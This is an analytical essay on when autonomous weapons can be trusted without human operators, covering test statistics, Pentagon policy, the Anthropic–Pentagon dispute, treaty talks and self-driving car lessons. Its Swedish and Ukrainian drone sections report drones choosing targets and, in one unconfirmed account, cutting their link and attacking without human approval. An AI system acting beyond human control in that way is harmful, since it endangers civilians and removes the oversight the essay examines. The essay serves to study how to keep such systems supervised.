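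Fast updates also conflict with thorough testing. Before fielding, a programme has to show that it can reprogram its weapon quickly. Speed matters because an enemy will change tactics and known faults remain dangerous until they are fixed. But if a full set of tests takes 30 days and the developer produces a new version each night, the version that passes is 30 versions old, and the unit has to choose between tested software and software that reflects last week's fighting.

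A practical compromise is to stop the software from learning in the field. Each weapon keeps a fixed version and records what happens. Engineers train a new version elsewhere, run a permanent set of safety tests along with some new ones, and release it to every unit at once, keeping the old version in case they need to revert. Under a related procedure, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve in advance a medical software manufacturer's plan for which changes it will make and how it will test them. Military programmes could borrow the idea, although they would need a faster route for changes that the enemy forces on them.

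A weapon that adjusts its own policy during a mission is much harder to certify. Ten drones could start a mission with identical software and behave differently within hours, and each could fire while running a version that no tester had examined. The directive doesn't explicitly ban such weapons, but it is hard to see how they could meet its requirement to test changes.

### Fewer people to check the tests

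Much of this work depends on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the armed services. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and directs what happens when the software changes.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous government staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Testing continues because the services run most of the tests themselves. But the services also want the weapons, so they may make the tests too easy, and an independent office is meant to catch this.

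Frequent software updates make the shortage worse. If 20 autonomous weapons each received one update a month, the office would face 240 updates a year, or about five for each of its 46 people, on top of its work on ships, aircraft and missiles. It would have to leave most of the updates to the services.

NOTUS reports that the Senate's 2026 defence bill would write parts of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Incident reports would be particularly useful because the Navy wouldn't even confirm what type of boat had capsized its towboat.

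### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy that would require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

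Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

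Earlier that day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said on X that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He wrote that it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms of operational decisions. The Pentagon later declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Arms Control Today calls the Pentagon's actions against the company unprecedented.

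The two sides disagreed about who should be able to rule out letting a current general-purpose model run a weapon alone. Neither statement claimed that such a model could do so safely. The Pentagon fairly argues that elected governments answer for military decisions and that a supplier can't foresee every battlefield. It also has its own reviews of reliability. But the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive, so "any lawful use" would allow uses that the directive now restricts. The limit in Anthropic's contract would remain if the policy changed.

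The dispute concerned large general-purpose models and has little bearing on the small programs that steer Ukraine's interceptors, whose reliability depends on quite different tests. The dispute partly led to the June memorandum. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the memorandum as urging closer work with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands.

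### Britain, the Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

Britain's main rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal. A wider British policy from 2022, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". It allows people to provide this either by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. Britain therefore doesn't require approval of each attack either. Its rules are broader than the American directive in one respect, because JSP 936 applies to AI throughout the defence ministry, including software that isn't part of a weapon.

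The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding law on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the kinds of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and use near civilians, and requiring a supervisor who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

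These proposals would rule out much that the American directive allows. A drone that searched for enemy soldiers by itself could pass the senior reviews but would violate the proposed ban on targeting people. Ukraine's interceptors attack uncrewed aircraft, so they would mostly comply if their operators had enough time to intervene. A weapon that learned during its mission would have trouble meeting the requirement for predictability.

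Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In October 2026 Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed negotiations on a new protocol, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries had wanted the draft a year sooner and that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons that month.

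Members of the conference in Geneva that November agreed that the experts already drafting rules would continue until 2028, but not that the result would be a treaty. The experts are to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The conference decides by consensus, so two objectors can block a proposal with 163 supporters. The decision puts no new limit on weapons that armies field in the meantime.

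### The laws of war during a combat trial

The laws of war make no exception for armies that test new weapons in combat. The most complete statement of the relevant rules is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Britain, Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States hasn't, but it accepts many of the same rules and requires legal reviews of its weapons.

Under the protocol, a state that develops or acquires a weapon must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Nobody may attack a person who is clearly surrendering.

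If a remote operator is available and could catch the mistakes of a system still in training, keeping that operator is probably a feasible precaution under these duties. The army needs a better reason to do without one than wanting to see how the machine behaves alone. Jamming might be one. Each trial also adds to what the commander knows, so sending a drone unsupervised over farmland is much harder to defend after it has twice mistaken tractors for armoured vehicles.

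An army can't count the training data as a benefit that justifies harming civilians, either. The protocol refers to a "concrete and direct" military advantage, and a better model next month or a test score is probably too remote to qualify.

### Where in a weapon's life control belongs

The best argument for human control of each attack is that the facts can change after designers, testers and planners have made their decisions. A soldier may drop his rifle, or a family may walk up to a parked truck. A person who sees the target just before impact can respond to changes that nobody foresaw. Human approval also limits how far an error spreads. Unlike a tired operator's single mistake, a fault in shared software can cause the same mistake in every drone that carries it before anyone has connected the first two incidents.

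The opposing argument is that late control is often only nominal. The Patriot crews had the authority to stop their missiles but lacked the information to use it. A general who decides in advance that a weapon may attack only ships, in one stretch of water, for two hours, can consult maps, lawyers and test results, while an operator with four seconds to decide cannot. Such limits also keep working when the enemy jams the link.

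The effect of such limits can be estimated. In a simple model, the expected number of mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles during one mission is

$$E = q\,d\,A$$

Here *q* is the chance that the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one and attacks it, *d* is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and *A* is the area searched. If *q* is 1 percent and there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, searching ten square kilometres leads to an average of one mistaken attack every five missions. Cutting the area to one square kilometre reduces this to one every 50 missions, with no improvement in the software.

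The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the planner knows who is in the area. If a refugee convoy arrives after launch and raises the density to 40 vehicles per square kilometre, the smaller search area would produce an average of 0.4 mistaken attacks, twice the figure that led the planner to shrink the area. An operator watching the video would see the convoy, but the limits would not change.

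The argument therefore depends largely on how much can change between the last human decision and the strike. For a missile interceptor over the sea, the gap may be a few seconds, in which little changes except the missile's position, so very little control is lost by relying on design and mission limits. For a drone that searches a road for an hour, the earlier decision goes out of date, and a person needs to look again before it attacks. The directive requires an attack to finish within a time that matches the commander's intentions, but leaves the commander to decide how long that may be.

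## How much evidence would justify removing the operator

A good record under supervision reflects the performance of both the machine and its operator. Suppose a drone makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 supervised missions and the operator catches 18 of them. The unit sees two failures, a rate of 0.2 percent, but without the operator it would have seen 20, a rate of 2 percent.

Counting failures under supervision doesn't show how good the machine is, because supervisors catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If the software made 20 errors in 1,000 missions and the operator caught 18, the unit would see two failures. If better software made only five errors and a less watchful operator caught three, the unit would still see two. Removing the operator would add 18 failures with the old software but only three with the new.

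Counting each takeover as a failure gives a better estimate of how the system performs unaided, but only if every takeover was necessary and someone noticed every error. The off-road vehicle trials gave reasons to doubt both. Measuring unaided performance properly requires trials in which nobody intervenes.

Whether 18 extra failures are acceptable depends on the task. If each wasted a P1-SUN interceptor, they would cost about $18,000, which may be less than keeping the operator would. The same number of strikes on families' cars would be intolerable.

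### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers look for the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The X-62A's 21 flights without a pilot takeover would show with the same confidence only that takeovers were necessary on fewer than about 13 percent of flights, even if every flight had used the same software.

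A single failure makes the test much longer. The testers then need the chance of zero or one failure to be 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

The solution is *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*, so establishing the same limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials, or about 6,300 with two failures.

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 3,000 trials but extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one failure, a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gets a second chance to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

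*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 percent confidence" in such a test means that a system whose true failure rate is above the limit would produce a clean record at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit. If an army tested 20 designs that each failed once in 1,000 trials, on average one of them would pass.

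A weapon that meets the reliability limit can also fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 trials is twice as reliable as the limit requires, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance.

### Using what engineers already know

Evidence from design and simulation can shorten the test. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way to include it. The assessor states how confident they are, before testing, that the system meets a strict engineering goal. The calculation then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits this statement. For a clean record, their result simplifies to

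$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Here θ is the confidence before testing that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, *p* is the highest failure rate allowed, and *c* is the confidence after *n* trials without a failure that the true rate is no higher than *p*.

With a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts 80 percent confident needs about 1,730 clean trials to become 95 percent confident. One who starts at 50 percent needs about 3,270, and one who starts at 10 percent needs about 5,710. Prior evidence reduces the testing needed only if it is strong, and a supplier's assurances would not be strong enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong evidence could come from verifying a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings a vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can check simple software much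 more thoroughly than a neural network.

### When trials stop counting

All of these calculations assume independent trials. If a unit flies 100 missions a day for 30 days, and fog or low sun affects every flight on a given day in the same way, it may have learned little more than it would from 30 flights. In that extreme case the upper limit on the failure rate is almost 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. For milder cases, statisticians use the approximation

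$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the 3,000 flights are worth about 500, and the limit rises to 0.6 percent. A clean record can't reveal ρ, because it contains no failures that could cluster. The practical remedy is to spread the flights over more days and places.

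A trial must also give the machine a chance to make the mistake in question. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a test in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. Passing that test 3,000 times would not show whether a drone would spare a civilian van. The ministry says that a human still decides on each strike, so for now the tests need only show that the drones can find and hit what a person has chosen. Letting the drones choose targets would require testing them in thousands of encounters with vehicles they should leave alone.

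An enemy who adapts makes test results harder to rely on, because testers sample conditions more or less at random, while an enemy looks for a condition in which the weapon fails and then recreates it. A camouflage pattern that fools a drone once in 5,000 test flights could fool it every time after the enemy notices and starts using it. A team playing the enemy can search for such weaknesses before the weapon is fielded, but if it finds none, nobody can convert that result into a failure rate.

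A software update can make earlier trials obsolete. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that a record of few accidents stops being valid statistical evidence as soon as the code changes. A company that retrains its model every night, as Scout AI does, would have to complete 3,000 trials in a day to prove a limit of 1 in 1,000 for any one version.

Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after a major update, or a move to a new environment, as two separate unknowns. Earlier trials count towards the new version only as far as the assessor can justify a connection between the two. A simple safety layer that stays the same while the network above it changes could provide only part of that connection, because a retrained network may make new kinds of mistakes for the layer to catch.

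### Five possible criteria

A proven failure limit is one of several standards that a military could use for handover.

| Criterion | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low takeover rate | Supervised trials already produce the data | It depends on the supervisor and the route, and doesn't measure failures without a supervisor |
| Proven failure limit | It measures the machine alone against a stated risk | It takes thousands of trials and covers one version in the conditions tested |
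| At least as good as human operators | It compares the machine with the real alternative | Armies need the human error rate in the same conditions |
| Silent running beside a human | The software can't cause harm while it collects evidence | It can't show where the machine's own actions would have led |
| Approval for set areas, targets and times | It limits the harm and the number of conditions to test | The conditions can change after approval |

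The takeover rate is the weakest evidence for removing the operator. Zhao and colleagues accept that companies can use its trend to plan development, but reject it as support for a safety claim. *Certified Control* notes that the published figures for cars include takeovers unrelated to safety.

### How car companies removed the safety driver

California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering rides to the public. It requires companies that test there to report their takeovers. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Waymo had 21 takeovers in 628,839 miles in 2020, and Cruise had 27 in 770,049. That is one every 29,945 miles for Waymo and one every 28,520 for Cruise, a difference of 5 percent that chance could easily explain. Both companies later ran cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel.

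On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A person driving the Cruise car would have had good reason to stay stopped and look for her.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise resumed testing with people behind the wheel, and that December its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

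One crash doesn't establish that Cruise's cars drove worse than Waymo's, and both companies had changed their software since 2020. But the takeover rates didn't reveal this failure, because a car almost never has a person trapped underneath it during ordinary test driving. Military systems will also meet rare situations that barely appear in their test records, such as a wounded soldier crawling out of a vehicle that a drone is about to hit.

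The New York Times reported in November 2023 that remote staff still intervened to assist Cruise's driverless cars every 2.5 to five miles. A military that announces a handover should specify which interventions have ended, since a drone that flies without a pilot may still depend on remote human assistance.

Keeping a driver is no guarantee either, as Uber's fatal crash in 2018 showed.

### Comparing machines with people

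Waymo's crash record is better evidence than a takeover rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* cites a study by Kusano and colleagues of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a safety driver aboard. Per mile, the cars had 57 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 85 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

The comparison works because such crashes are common enough to count, but deaths are too rare for this. If 7.14 million miles pass without a death, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 42 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 30 times the American average of about 1.3. Lowering the limit to that average would take roughly 230 million miles without a death. For the rarest and worst failures, even a company with millions of miles of driving has to rely partly on less serious accidents and on evidence about design.

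Police reports and insurance claims record how often human drivers crash, but few militaries know how often their drone pilots attack the wrong vehicle. They would have to measure it by giving people and software the same scenarios, including some with civilians present. If people made mistakes in 2 percent of decisions and the software in 1 percent, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would need about 1,800 decisions from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

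The test should also count missed targets and attacks on civilians separately, because software that matches people on average may still make worse mistakes.

### Silent running

Developers can gather evidence of how well software performs without letting it control the machine. In silent running, often called shadow mode, a human operator controls the machine while the software receives the same sensor data and records what it would have done. The operator must not see the software's choices, or automation bias will lead the operator to agree with them more often than they otherwise would.

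Reviewers then examine the disagreements. Suppose a pilot and a recognition program each make 10,000 decisions about possible targets and disagree on 150. The reviewers find that the program was wrong in 90 cases and the pilot in 40, and they can't settle the other 20. The program's error rate so far is therefore 0.9 to 1.1 percent.

Evaluators also have to check some of the decisions where the software and the pilot agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. If a random sample of 500 agreements contains two shared mistakes, there are probably about 40 in the whole set. With these included, the software's error rate rises to between 1.3 and 1.5 percent, while the pilot's is 0.8 to 1.0 percent. The pilot should keep the job for now, although two mistakes are too few for a precise estimate.

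Ukraine's drone pilots fly so many missions that running an autonomous system silently alongside them could quickly produce a large sample. It would include flights on which a pilot looked at a vehicle and decided not to attack, which collections of confirmed strikes tend to lack.

Silent running is much less informative about steering. If the software would have turned left but the pilot turns right, the rest of the flight follows the pilot's route, and nobody learns what the software would have encountered on its own. The software's small errors also don't accumulate as they would if it were flying. Silent running is therefore a good test of separate decisions, such as whether an object is a legitimate target, but software that flies or drives still needs trials in which it has control.

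### The Swedish test and limits set in advance

A weapon tested on four kinds of terrain, by day and night, and in three kinds of weather would face 24 combinations of conditions. Showing that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each combination separately would take about 72,000 trials without a failure. Approving it for one combination would take about 3,000, which is a good reason to hand over one narrow task at a time.

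A drone test in Sweden in January 2026 shows what such a task might look like. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone "relied on a human-drawn map". The other details here come from a Ukrainian summary of that article. People defined the mission, set its limits and pressed a button to start it. The drone, a BAE Systems ALMA running software from the Swedish company Scaleout, detected several objects on a snow-covered test range. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

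The drone chose the individual target, but people had chosen the place and the limits, and they knew what was on the range. The data link stayed connected throughout, so the pilot could presumably have stepped in. That made the test a supervised one, and it didn't show how the drone would behave under jamming. One success is also very weak statistical evidence, because a single clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95 percent.

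Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a similar test at Karlskoga, but it names a different drone, so this may have been another flight. No operator took part in the pursuit. The software scored each object it detected with a weighted formula and could switch to a higher-scoring target during the mission. Whoever sets those weights makes part of the targeting decision in advance, so an approval should cover the weights as well as the map.

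The company also acknowledges that snow, camouflage and new kinds of target will make its recognition models less accurate over time. Its remedy is to send updated models to individual drones or whole swarms "without manual intervention". That would keep the software current but also let an untested version replace the approved one.

Restricting autonomous drones to a set area is not enough to justify removing the operator. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a Ukrainian defence industry figure's account of a test two years earlier, in which people set drones to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes what appears to be the same test. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human approval. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy,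 a drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If he is right, the boundary protected only people outside the area, and the drones' instructions made no exception for a medic or a surrendering soldier inside it.

Limiting autonomous weapons to particular types of target predates modern AI. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radars and attacks them without having their positions at launch. A radar's transmissions make it easier to distinguish from its surroundings than a van in a camera image.

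Boundaries also have a technical weakness, because a drone can keep its attacks within them only if its position estimate is correct. If an enemy's false navigation signals shift that estimate by three kilometres, the area in which the drone will attack moves by the same distance. The drone therefore needs a second way to check its position, such as comparing the ground with stored images, and should end the mission if the two results do not match.

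### When supervision should return

Approval should come with conditions that end it, and commanders should agree on them beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a failure. A system should go back to supervision when:

- it attacks or nearly attacks civilians or friendly forces
- it moves to a place, season or kind of target that its trials did not cover
- the enemy introduces a countermeasure that affects it
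- an update changes its recognition or control software
- its failures exceed the number that the approved rate would predict.

The first condition should apply to every machine with the same software, just as California's suspension covered all of Cruise's driverless cars in the state.

The last condition needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a military has approved a drone on the basis that it fails no more than once in 1,000 missions. A drone that just met that standard would still have about a 9 percent chance of failing two or more times in 500 missions, but only a 1.4 percent chance of failing three or more times. Three failures would therefore be a reasonable trigger if the failures were minor, but waiting for three attacks on civilians would be indefensible.

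Failures also have to be detected once the operator is gone. There is no longer a takeover log, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own recording. A unit could send a second drone to film a random sample of strikes, or keep an operator on one mission in ten. If it reviews only 10 percent of missions, it will on average miss nine failures for every one it finds, so the trigger has to apply to the reviewed missions alone. With 50 reviewed missions in that block of 500, even two failures would be strong evidence that the failure rate is above the approved rate, which would produce two failures in only about one in 800 such blocks.

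Restoring supervision should require much less evidence than removing it. Restoring it when there is no fault slows the system somewhat and takes up some of the operators' time, while a missed fault can repeat in every machine. Air defence is the main exception, because slowing interceptors during a mass attack could let drones reach a city. During such an attack, commanders could restore supervision first in the sectors where friendly aircraft fly and leave the others unchanged until the attack ends.

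Returning to human supervision is possible only if trained operators are still available. A unit that reassigns its pilots after a handover can't bring them back within an hour, and pilots who haven't flown for six months will have lost some of their skill. Keeping a few in practice reduces the savings from automation, so the original decision to remove operators should account for that cost. A return to supervision will also have no effect under jamming if the drones keep attacking when they lose the link.
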